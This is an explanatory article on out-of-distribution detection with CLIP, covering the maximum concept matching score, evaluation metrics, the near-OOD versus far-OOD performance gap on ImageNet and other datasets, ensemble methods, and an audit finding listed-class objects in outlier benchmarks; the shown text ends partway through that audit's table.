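# Near-OOD failure of CLIP-based detectors and flaws in open-set benchmarks

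## How CLIP is used to detect images of unlisted classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the categories a machine learning model can handle. In image classification, those categories form a finite list of class names, the label list. An ordinary classifier outputs a name from that list for any image, so a food classifier will label a selfie as a dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and that of a self-driving car, which should hand control to the driver when something unfamiliar appears on the road. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and assigns each image a score. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the system treats the image as an outlier and discards the classifier's output.

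Since 2021, many detectors have used CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP is convenient because the user only has to supply the class names. CLIP-based detectors do well when an image is very different from everything on the list, such as a close-up of knitted fabric when the list names household objects. They do much worse when the image shows a close relative of a listed class, such as a dog breed missing from a list of other breeds. The size of that gap is hard to measure, partly because some of the image collections used to represent unlisted classes contain listed objects.

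### From a list of names to a classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which consists of two neural networks. The image encoder converts a picture into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in CLIP-B/16, a version common in detection work). The text encoder converts text into a vector of the same length. Because both vectors are in the same space, one can compare a picture with a sentence by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

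CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, which gives N² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only N are genuine. Training raises the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. The loss function measures how well each image can be matched to its own text among the N texts, and each text to its own image.

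CLIP can classify images without a fixed set of classes, and switching to a different list takes seconds. The user writes a sentence for each class name, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and runs the sentences through the text encoder once. This produces one vector per class, and these vectors replace the learned weights of an ordinary classifier. The image encoder then turns a new image into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with it. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images of the classes.

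On ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly. That matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Using the default sentence instead of the bare class name raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 sentences added another 3.5. Some bare names are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the crane on a building site and another for the bird.

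CLIP is uneven at separating closely related classes. Radford and colleagues compared its zero-shot classifier with a simple supervised classifier fitted on ResNet-50 features. CLIP was more than 20 percentage points ahead on car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 points behind on flower species and aircraft variants. Telling an unlisted flower from a listed one requires the same kind of distinction, so these results suggest that CLIP-based detectors would struggle with it.

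### From a classifier to a detector

The classifier as described always outputs some listed name. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned it into a detector with a score they call maximum concept matching (MCM). Let $x$ be the image vector and $t_c$ the text vector of class $c$. Then

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{c} \frac{\exp(\cos(x, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(x, t_j)/\tau)}$$

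where K is the number of labels. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the K similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the best match: a small τ pushes the top value towards 1, and a large τ flattens all the values towards 1/K. The detector accepts the image as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it shows an object of a listed class, if the score reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise it flags the image as OOD. Ming and colleagues choose λ so that a high fraction of ID images, typically 95%, pass.

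The softmax in MCM gives a higher score when the best match stands out from the other labels. As an invented example, suppose the list is "tabby cat", "lorry" and "teapot". A photograph of a tabby has cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.15 with the three text vectors, and a photograph of a fern has 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. These values are realistic because cosines between images and texts in CLIP tend to be low even for correct matches. Scoring by the largest raw similarity ranks the fern above the tabby, although the fern is not on the list. With τ = 1, MCM ranks them correctly, giving the tabby 0.355 and the fern 0.336, which is barely above the minimum possible score of one third.

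Ming and colleagues found that on ImageNet-1K, with λ set to keep 95% of ID images, a detector using the largest raw cosine from CLIP-B/16 accepted 69% of outliers on average, while MCM accepted 43%. They set τ to 1 in nearly all their experiments, far above the values it takes during CLIP's training (Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07), so the scores fall in a very narrow range. With 100 labels, the threshold was about 0.011, and the lowest possible score is 0.01.

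They also proved that the softmax score accepts no more outliers than the raw cosine does if two conditions hold. First, an outlier's similarities must be nearly level across the list, meaning that once the best match is left out, the highest of the remaining similarities exceeds their average by less than some small δ. Second, the temperature must be above a certain bound, which they estimated at 0.65 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, well below τ = 1.

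The assumption fits the fern well but is less convincing for a relative of a listed class. A Siamese cat in the invented example might have similarities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.15. Its profile would look just like the tabby's, and it would score 0.352 against the tabby's 0.355. If real similarities are like these, a threshold that keeps most tabbies is unlikely to flag many Siamese cats as unlisted. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

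MCM uses only the names on the list. Other CLIP-based detectors add negative labels, which are words from outside the list that an outlier can match instead. The close equivalent of MCM for supervised classifiers is the maximum softmax probability, a 2017 baseline that applies the same formula to the outputs of a network trained on labelled images. The distinction matters because several of the most informative experiments on similar outliers tested these supervised classifiers.

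### What counts as out-of-distribution

In supervised learning, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is naturally defined relative to the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), the benchmark that most current papers follow, defines a distribution as OOD if its probability lies where the reference distribution of images and labels has almost none. Its example is a photograph of a car in a task about classifying animals.

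Defining OOD relative to the training data is almost useless for CLIP, because its 400 million captioned web images include cars, animals and nearly everything else. Ming and colleagues therefore define OOD by the label list alone. An image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whether or not CLIP saw such objects in training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adopts the same definition. Some researchers dispute it, but nearly all CLIP experiments use it.

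The same photograph can therefore be ID in one test and OOD in another. Ming and colleagues built two small subsets of ImageNet, one of 10 classes and one of 20, with similar categories split between them, such as dogs in one and wolves in the other. They ran the test in both directions, so the wolves were OOD in one run and ID in the other.

The definition concerns classes, but images can also differ in ways unrelated to class. Researchers distinguish two kinds of change between the reference data and the test data. Here, x denotes the image and y denotes its label.

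- **Semantic shift** is a change in which classes appear. Yang and colleagues write it as P(y) ≠ P′(y), with labels turning up in the test that are not on the list.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same: P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A pencil sketch of a listed dog breed is still a dog of that breed.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift differently, as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) held fixed. Taken literally, this is hard to achieve, because new classes bring new images, and Yang and colleagues note that a shift in P(y) triggers one in P(x). This definition is better read as an ideal for test design, in which the outliers should resemble the ID images in everything except their class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the more usual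 definition, the appearance of classes not seen during training, but for CLIP "not seen during training" has to be read as "not on the list".

A detector should react only to semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry photograph of a dog should still count as a dog, and they tested detectors by adding corrupted, re-drawn and re-collected ImageNet pictures to the ID side. Most of the methods they compared, nearly all built on supervised classifiers, lost more than ten points of AUROC (defined below) against similar outliers. The detectors had been responding in part to image style. A detector can therefore score well on a test whose outliers also differ in style without recognising new classes well.

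### Near and far outliers

An outlier is near-OOD if its class is closely related to a listed one, and far-OOD if it is unlike the listed classes in subject and usually also in image style. This distinction roughly matches the two kinds of shift. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, put datasets with only semantic shift in the near group and datasets that also have an obvious covariate shift in the far group.

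Judging whether a dataset is near or far by the meanings of its labels works for small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny images. House numbers and texture patches are plainly far from airplanes and birds. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 very varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that label meanings alone could not settle which datasets were near it. They instead grouped the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is a sensible way to get an easy group and a hard group, but it makes the common finding that near-OOD detection on ImageNet is harder than far-OOD detection partly circular, because the near-OOD sets were chosen for being hard. To show that class similarity causes the difficulty, a test must fix the relation between listed and unlisted classes in advance.

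### Two measures of a detector

Nearly all results in this field use one of two metrics, both given as percentages. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. Random scoring gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better, and random scoring gives about 95%.

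Take ten invented scores, on a more readable scale than MCM's:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.55 |
| Five outliers | 0.83, 0.60, 0.43, 0.35, 0.20 |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one ID image and one outlier, in which the ID image scores higher. There are 25 pairs here. The ID images at 0.92 and 0.88 each score higher than all five outliers, those at 0.81 and 0.74 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than three. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%.

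For FPR@95, at least 95% of the ID images must pass the threshold. There are only five, and four would be 80%, so all five must pass and the threshold drops to 0.55. Two of the five outliers, scoring 0.83 and 0.60, also pass, so FPR@95 is 40%.

FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.10 instead of 0.55, AUROC would fall to 72%, but FPR@95 would rise to 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept that image also accepts every outlier. AUROC and FPR@95 can therefore rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

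Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive, which changes FPR@95. Ming and colleagues treat ID images as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the ten scores, catching every outlier means flagging every image that scores 0.83 or lower, including three of the five ID images, so the same detector gets 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing results across papers.

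### The usual test on ImageNet-1K

The standard setup uses the 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names as the label list and takes ID images from the ImageNet-1K validation set. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 of those 50,000 images for testing and 5,000 for tuning. The outliers come from other datasets, which are treated as containing no ImageNet classes.

Ming and colleagues used an older suite of four far-OOD sets: iNaturalist (photographs of species), SUN and Places (both photographs of scenes), and Textures. Miyai and colleagues say these sets may be easy to separate from ImageNet because they are far from it in meaning, and Wang and colleagues cite Places as a set that differs in both its classes and its kind of image. The ImageNet-1K test in OpenOOD v1.5 omits SUN and Places. Its far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and its near group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. The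 sizes below come from Zhang and colleagues and from *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024).

| Outlier set | Group | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | far | plant species, sampled from a larger collection of plants and animals | 10,000 |
| Textures | far | surface patterns in 47 categories | 5,640 |
| OpenImage-O | far | varied photographs, selected one by one from the Open Images collection | 17,632 |
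| SSB-hard | near | 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger database around ImageNet-1K | 49,000 |
| NINCO | near | 64 classes, with every image checked by hand for ImageNet-1K objects | 5,879 |

The near-OOD figure is the average over the two near sets, so NINCO's 5,879 images count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000. The two sets are also near in different senses. SSB-hard comes from the same parent database as the ID images, which keeps differences in style small. NINCO's images were checked by hand, and the set is in the near group because detectors perform poorly on it. To tune a detector's settings, Zhang and colleagues pair the 5,000 ID images with 1,763 outliers from OpenImage-O, a far set. A method with many settings may therefore be tuned to distant outliers before it is tested on outliers that resemble the ID images.

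Papers still use both suites. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates on the four old sets and the near and far groups, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the five sets in the table.

SSB-hard comes from a neighbouring field, open-set recognition. Researchers in that field used to train a classifier on some classes of a single dataset and use the remaining classes as the unknowns, while work on OOD detection took its unknowns from entirely different datasets. Yang and colleagues pointed out that both were testing for semantic shift. CLIP-based work has since adopted the open-set practice by splitting ImageNet's own classes into listed and unlisted ones, and Miyai and colleagues now treat open-set recognition as the hard case of OOD detection.

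## The same detectors on distant and on similar outliers

Few papers that introduce CLIP-based detectors test them on outliers close to the listed classes. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) did so in *COOkeD* for five published detectors under one protocol. They kept each detector's official code, temperature and sentence template and changed only the data, using the OpenOOD v1.5 splits and two further datasets of textures and satellite photographs. The three detectors that matter most here are MCM; GL-MCM, which adds a term that matches the names against local patches of the image; and NegLabel, which adds thousands of negative labels chosen from the lexical database WordNet because they are unlike the listed names.

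### The gap on ImageNet-1K

With the 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names as the label list, every CLIP detector did much worse on the near group (SSB-hard and NINCO) than on the far group (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). The table gives AUROC in percent. The two ResNet-50 rows are for supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet, with figures from the OpenOOD leaderboard.

| Detector | Model | Near | Far |
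|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | CLIP-B/16 | 68.9 | 91.3 |
| GL-MCM | CLIP-B/16 | 71.0 | 92.0 |
| NegLabel | CLIP-B/16 | 73.2 | 94.7 |
| MCM | CLIP-L/14 | 73.3 | 91.5 |
| GL-MCM | CLIP-L/14 | 73.9 | 90.9 |
| NegLabel | CLIP-L/14 | 77.9 | 94.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | supervised ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| SCALE | supervised ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 96.5 |

On CLIP-B/16, all three detectors score 21 or 22 points lower on near outliers than on far ones. The larger CLIP-L/14 adds three to five points on near outliers but almost nothing on far ones, where GL-MCM drops by a point.

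The plain softmax score on a ResNet-50 beats all three CLIP-B/16 detectors on near outliers but loses to all three on far ones. Supervised training probably explains the near result, because it teaches the network to distinguish each listed class from the listed classes most similar to it. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 67.0% for zero-shot CLIP-B/16. SCALE, which rescales a trained network's activations before scoring, beats every CLIP detector in the table on both groups. The leaderboard also lists a near-OOD AUROC of 95.2% for the supervised method CombOOD, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had trouble reproducing its results with the official code and left it out of their experiments.

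The CLIP detectors have the advantage of needing no labelled photographs, but on this label list they clearly beat a basic supervised detector only when the outliers are distant. On near outliers, NegLabel on CLIP-L/14 is the only CLIP detector in the table that beats the plain softmax score, and it leads by less than two points.

The near results look even worse at the threshold a user would set. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) measured FPR@95 for MCM on the same five outlier sets, first with CLIP and then with two image-text models from 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, in versions that use the same patch size as CLIP-B/16. The figures are the percentages of outliers accepted, so lower is better.

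| Outlier set | Group | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 88.7 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| NINCO | near | 79.9 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| iNaturalist | far | 31.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Textures | far | 59.5 | 54.1 | 42.7 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 43.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 |

Newer models do better, but the best near result in the table (65.8%) is still worse than the worst far result (59.5%). Part of the figure for SSB-hard comes from images that a detector is right to accept because they show a listed object. Such images cannot explain much of the figure for NINCO, because NINCO's creators checked every image by hand for listed objects.

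OpenOOD chose the near sets for being hard, so some gap between the two groups was bound to appear. The texture and satellite tests described below do not have this problem, because their near outliers are the classes left over when a dataset is split in two.

### Why a close relative passes

The invented Siamese cat scored almost as high as a listed tabby under MCM. A second invented example shows that a lower temperature does not prevent this. Its label list is dalmatian, tabby cat and fire truck, and its temperature τ is 0.01, the value CLIP learned in training. The example includes a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog whose breed is not on the list, and a poor photograph of a listed class.

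| Image | dalmatian | tabby cat | fire truck | Score, τ = 0.01 | Score, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a dalmatian | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.000 | 0.362 |
| Dalmatian half hidden by a fence | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.980 | 0.345 |
| Great Pyrenees (unlisted) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.354 |
| Knitted texture (unlisted) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.175 | 0.51 | 0.335 |

Dividing the three cosines for the Great Pyrenees by 0.01 gives 26, 19 and 15. Relative to the best label's term in the softmax denominator, the other two terms are $e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$ and $e^{-11} \approx 0.00002$, so the top softmax value is 1/1.0009, or about 0.999. For the texture, the divided values are 18, 17 and 17.5, and the top softmax value is $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.51$.

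The texture gets a low score because no label fits it better than the others. The dog gets a high one because "dalmatian" fits a dog much better than "tabby cat" or "fire truck" does. The score measures how well the best label fits relative to the rest of the list, not whether that label is correct, and on a list with one dog breed, that breed will be the clear best fit for any dog. A threshold low enough to keep the half-hidden dalmatian also accepts the Great Pyrenees. The raw cosine would not help here, since its value of 0.26 for the Great Pyrenees lies between the values for the two dalmatian photographs.

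MCM runs at τ = 1, where the scores are closer together but come out in the same order. De la Jara and colleagues proved a result that makes the reason plain. If every cosine for an image rises by the same amount, MCM does not change, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. When τ is large compared with the spread of the cosines, as it is at τ = 1, the score is approximately

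$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_c \cos(x,t_c) - \operatorname{mean}_c \cos(x,t_c)\right)$$

with K the number of labels. For the Great Pyrenees the best cosine is 0.26 and the average is 0.20, which gives 1/3 + 0.06/3 = 0.353, against the exact 0.354. So MCM ranks images by how far the best label stands above the average label. On their main benchmarks, scoring by that difference directly changed FPR@95 by less than 0.2 points.

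They call this difference sharpness, and they call the best raw cosine the level. MCM keeps sharpness and discards level. To put level back, they built a wrapper that compares an image with up to 1,000 unlabelled ID images on three scores (the original detector's, a level score and a sharpness score). It converts each score to a percentile and keeps the lowest, so an image has to look typical on all three to pass. On ImageNet-1K with CLIP-B/16, the wrapper cut MCM's FPR@95 from 31.9% to 16.0% on iNaturalist, but only from 79.9% to 72.0% on NINCO and from 88.7% to 85.5% on SSB-hard. This fits the invented example, in which the Great Pyrenees has both a high level and a sharp peak, so the added scores give little reason to reject it. The wrapper doesn't reliably help even on far outliers, though. With SigLIP 2 in place of CLIP, it made MCM worse on all five sets.

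### Outlier classes graded by difficulty

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, replaced the crude two-way split into near and far with eleven levels of difficulty. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes, every parent or subtype of an ImageNet-1K class ("bear", when "brown bear" is listed), duplicates, and classes that tend to appear in the same photograph as a listed one, as pool tables and pool balls do.

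The levels depend on the model under test. For each remaining class, they averaged the model's confidence over 150 images, and a high average meant the class was hard for that model to reject. They sorted the classes by this average, slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list and chose eleven windows, from easiest (level 0) to hardest (level 10). They then tested the model on 50 other images per class.

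They did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers and then for CLIP. The best CLIP version, with a large ResNet image encoder, had a higher average AUROC across all levels than 96% of the other models, without any training on ImageNet labels. Its lead shrank as the levels rose, and at level 10 it fell below the median model. The pattern was similar among three ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet labels, one trained with a semi-supervised recipe and one from CLIP. The CLIP network was ahead up to level 6 and behind after that.

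Each model has its own hardest classes, so it is not obvious that models can be compared at level 10. Galil and colleagues give an argument that partly justifies the comparison. Suppose a supervised model gets a higher AUROC on its own hardest 1,000 classes than CLIP gets on CLIP's hardest 1,000. The supervised model does at least as well on any other 1,000 classes, so it must also beat CLIP on CLIP's hardest classes, ignoring error in estimating which classes are hardest. More than half of the supervised models meet this condition, so they beat CLIP on the classes where CLIP does worst. The argument doesn't show how CLIP would do on the classes where those models do worst.

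They suggest that CLIP's errors come from the class names. The list contains "monarch butterfly", and the outliers include the viceroy, a butterfly so similar that every model in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. Supervised classifiers make this mistake because the two insects look alike. CLIP may also make it for butterflies that look quite different, because text containing the word "butterfly" matches a picture of any butterfly fairly well.

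Galil and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and also point out that the texts "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are close to each other. That closeness cannot be the direct cause, because a detector of this kind never encodes the names of unlisted classes. The score depends on how well an unlisted butterfly's image matches the listed name. A direct test would replace "monarch butterfly" with a name that doesn't contain "butterfly" and check whether the other butterflies score lower.

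Galil and colleagues scored CLIP by its highest raw cosine and report that adding a softmax made its detection of unlisted classes mediocre. Ming and colleagues found the reverse in their MCM tests on far outliers, where softmax at τ = 1 was much better than the raw cosine. The two tests used different outliers and mostly different CLIP models, so neither result refutes the other. But the choice of score matters, and a ranking of scores on one kind of outlier is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

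### Shorter label lists and the first hard test

The results so far used a list of 1,000 class names. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran the detectors with ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and kept the same near and far outlier sets. With CLIP-B/16, MCM's AUROC rose from 68.9% to 84.6% on near outliers and from 91.3% to 96.9% on far ones. NegLabel reached 86.1% on near outliers and 98.0% on far ones. De la Jara and colleagues found a similar improvement in FPR@95, with MCM accepting 53.3% of NINCO, down from 79.9% with the full list.

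Humblot-Renaux and colleagues take this as a sign that a longer list makes the task harder. The formula for MCM at τ = 1 may explain why. Each added name is another possible match for an outlier, so the outlier's best cosine can rise but not fall, while the average over the list may barely change. The best cosine of an ID image usually rises little, because its own name is already on the list. In the invented example, removing "dalmatian" from the list would leave the Great Pyrenees with cosines of 0.19 and 0.15, and its best cosine would be only 0.02 above the average instead of 0.06.

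The comparison changes more than the length of the class list. Cutting 800 names removes many of the similar classes that made an SSB-hard or NINCO image a near outlier. The remaining ID images are also easier to classify. In De la Jara and colleagues' run, zero-shot CLIP-B/16 classifies 91.8% of ImageNet-200 correctly, against 67.1% of ImageNet-1K. Their experiment with random subsets of ImageNet classes isolates length somewhat better. In it, the highest raw cosine fell further behind MCM as the list grew, so how fast performance declines with length depends on the score.

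List length also helps explain why the earliest evidence on similar outliers was so encouraging. In 2022, Ming and colleagues tested MCM on their two small ImageNet subsets, with ImageNet-10 as the label list and ImageNet-20 as the outliers. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.7% and accepted only 5.0% of the outliers at a threshold that kept 95% of ID images. Their baseline was the Mahalanobis distance, which averages CLIP's image vectors for each class's labelled photographs and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average, allowing for how the vectors spread. It reached an AUROC of 85.6% and accepted 78.3% of the outliers. The 13.1-point gap in AUROC is the paper's headline result for similar classes. With the two subsets swapped, MCM's AUROC was 98.1% and the Mahalanobis distance's was 89.9%.

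This was an achievement for a detector with no training on the task, and it showed that class names carry useful information. But the test was much easier than SSB-hard or NINCO, as the class lists show.

- ImageNet-10 contains a warplane, a sports car, a brambling (a small finch), a Siamese cat, an antelope, a Swiss mountain dog, a bullfrog, a garbage truck, a horse and a container ship.
- ImageNet-20 contains, among others, a timber wolf, an Arctic fox, a brown bear, a zebra, two lizards, a canoe, a tank, a balloon and a space shuttle.

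The closest pairs are horse and zebra, or mountain dog and wolf. No outlier is a second breed of dog or cat, and many have no close relative on the list. The 13-point margin also doesn't measure the value of text very well, because the Mahalanobis distance was a weak baseline. A linear classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on CLIP's image vectors reached 98.3% using its softmax score, within half a point of MCM.

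### Textures and satellite photographs

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of single objects, the kind of picture CLIP handles best. To test other kinds of images, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used two datasets that already came with a split into listed and unlisted classes. DTD is the texture collection that serves as a far outlier set for ImageNet. Here, 23 of its texture names are on the label list and the other 24 are near outliers. PatternNet contains satellite photographs of 38 kinds of land use and structure, with 19 on the label list and 19 as near outliers. The near outliers share the style of the ID images and differ only in class. Far outliers came from other datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of scenes. The table gives AUROC for CLIP-B/16.

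| Detector | DTD near | DTD far | PatternNet near | PatternNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 61.8 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 86.8 |
| GL-MCM | 61.9 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 91.3 |
| NegLabel | 55.0 | 90.7 | 65.9 | 98.5 |

NegLabel detects far outliers better than MCM on both datasets but detects near outliers worse. On the near outliers for textures, it is barely better than guessing. This may be because of how it selects words. De la Jara and colleagues found that it selects nearly the same WordNet words regardless of the label list. About 90% of the words it selected for CIFAR-100 and for handwritten digits matched those for ImageNet. Such a general vocabulary includes words that match a photograph of a street, but it is unlikely to include words that distinguish one texture from another.

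Some of the errors on textures are debatable. The list includes "polka-dotted" but not "dotted", and "meshed" but not "grid". Accepting a dotted cloth as polka-dotted is a minor mistake. However, this overlap cannot account for scores as low as 62%, because in another experiment Humblot-Renaux and colleagues built a far better detector from CLIP's own image vectors. They trained a linear classifier on those vectors, without changing the image encoder, and scored images by the classifier's maximum softmax probability.

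| Near-OOD AUROC | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear classifier on CLIP image vectors | Supervised ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 59.6 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
| PatternNet | 72.5 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| ImageNet-1K (NINCO only) | 75.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 |

Zero-shot CLIP here uses its learned temperature, so its figures differ slightly from MCM's. The first two columns use the same image encoder. On textures and satellite photographs, then, the image vectors contain the information that separates listed from unlisted classes, but the comparison with the class names does not use it. The same problem affects classification among the listed classes, where zero-shot CLIP gets 55.8% of textures and 70.1% of satellite images right, against 83.7% and 99.6% for the linear classifier. On ImageNet-1K the linear classifier gains less than two points on NINCO, so either the names are not the main obstacle there or labelled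 photographs do not remove it.

The near-far gap also varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, MCM with CLIP-B/16 scored 73.6% on near outliers and 79.1% on far ones, while NegLabel did worse on far outliers (66.8%) than on near ones (70.1%).

*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for this kind of research, also found CLIP-based detectors weak outside CLIP's usual range. It tested three of them on a task about almonds, chosen because its classes and near outliers are comparatively simple. They generally did worse than specialised detectors, and CLIP was also weak at classifying the listed classes. The paper concludes that such models "inevitably fail" on specialised data outside their training distribution, which is more than three detectors on one task can support. The claim does agree with the texture and satellite results, which at least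 show that a detector with a good ImageNet score can do poorly on other kinds of images.

### Averaging CLIP with trained classifiers

COOkeD, the method that gives Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' paper its name, combines three classifiers for the same label list:

- an ordinary network such as a ResNet-50, trained on labelled images of the listed classes;
- the linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors;
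- zero-shot CLIP, at its learned temperature.

Each produces a softmax probability for every listed class, and the method averages the three with equal weight. The detector's score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{c} \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average for class c. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when it is spread evenly, so a high value marks an outlier.

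Suppose that in the invented example, zero-shot CLIP gives the Great Pyrenees a probability of 0.999 for dalmatian. The trained network, which has learned that dalmatians have spots, gives 0.60 for dalmatian, 0.35 for tabby cat and 0.05 for fire truck, and the linear classifier gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The averages are 0.77, 0.20 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.64. For a clear dalmatian, where all three classifiers give dalmatian a probability near 1, the entropy would be around 0.1. The two trained classifiers can lower the averaged confidence when CLIP is confidently wrong, provided they do not make the same mistake.

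It also matters whether the classifiers' probabilities are averaged before or after taking the maximum. If one classifier puts 0.9 on dalmatian and another puts 0.9 on tabby cat, averaging their top values gives 0.9, which hides the disagreement. Averaging the probabilities first leaves no class much above 0.5. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the top values was consistently the worst option. Entropy beat the maximum probability mainly on far outliers.

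On ImageNet-1K, with a ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16, the three-way average reached 76.3% on near outliers and 93.5% on far ones. The near figure is seven points above MCM, but the ResNet-50 alone already had 76.0%. Adding CLIP mainly improved the far result, which rose from 85.2%. The near figure averages 83.0% on NINCO and 69.6% on SSB-hard. Using CLIP-L/14 raised the near and far figures to 81.7% and 95.2%, about level with SCALE on a single ResNet-50 (81.4% and 96.5%). The combination classifies more accurately than the single ResNet-50, at 83.0% against 76.2%.

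COOkeD's gain over CLIP alone is much larger on unfamiliar images. With the ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16, its near-OOD AUROC was 79.4% on textures and 92.5% on satellite photographs, against 61.8% and 71.9% for MCM. But with a ResNet-18, and with maximum probability as the score for both, the linear classifier alone beat the combination, by 80.7% to 77.7% on textures and 96.3% to 94.3% on satellite photographs. Averaging in a zero-shot classifier that is weak on the task can lower the AUROC. The case for COOkeD is that it rarely does badly anywhere, which is useful when it is not known in advance which member will fail.

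It is also less convenient than using CLIP alone. The user needs labelled images of every listed class to train a full network and a linear layer, and must retrain both whenever the label list changes. Each test image goes through two large networks instead of one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that this does not suit applications with little computing power at test time, though it takes less computation than the usual ensemble, which trains several full networks.

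Training on one set of photographs also makes a detector more sensitive to changes in image style. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added corrupted, redrawn and re-collected pictures to the ImageNet-1K side of the test and averaged the near and far AUROC. The three-way combination with a ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16 fell from 84.9% to 69.0%. An ensemble of three zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes, with no additional training, fell from 83.3% to 74.8%.

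## The audit that found ImageNet objects in outlier sets

Every comparison of near and far outliers above assumes that the outlier sets contain only outliers. To check this, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets commonly paired with ImageNet-1K for objects from its 1,000 classes. They excluded images they could not decide on. In nine of the eleven sets, at least a fifth of the remaining images showed an object from one of those classes.

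| Outlier set | How its makers chose the images | Share showing a listed object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories judged absent from ImageNet-1K | 59.5% |
| Species | species judged absent from ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the listed ones in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the listed ones in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes that passed Galil and colleagues' filters | 38.2% |
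| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes that seemed not to overlap | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| Textures | photographs of 47 surface patterns | 25.6% |
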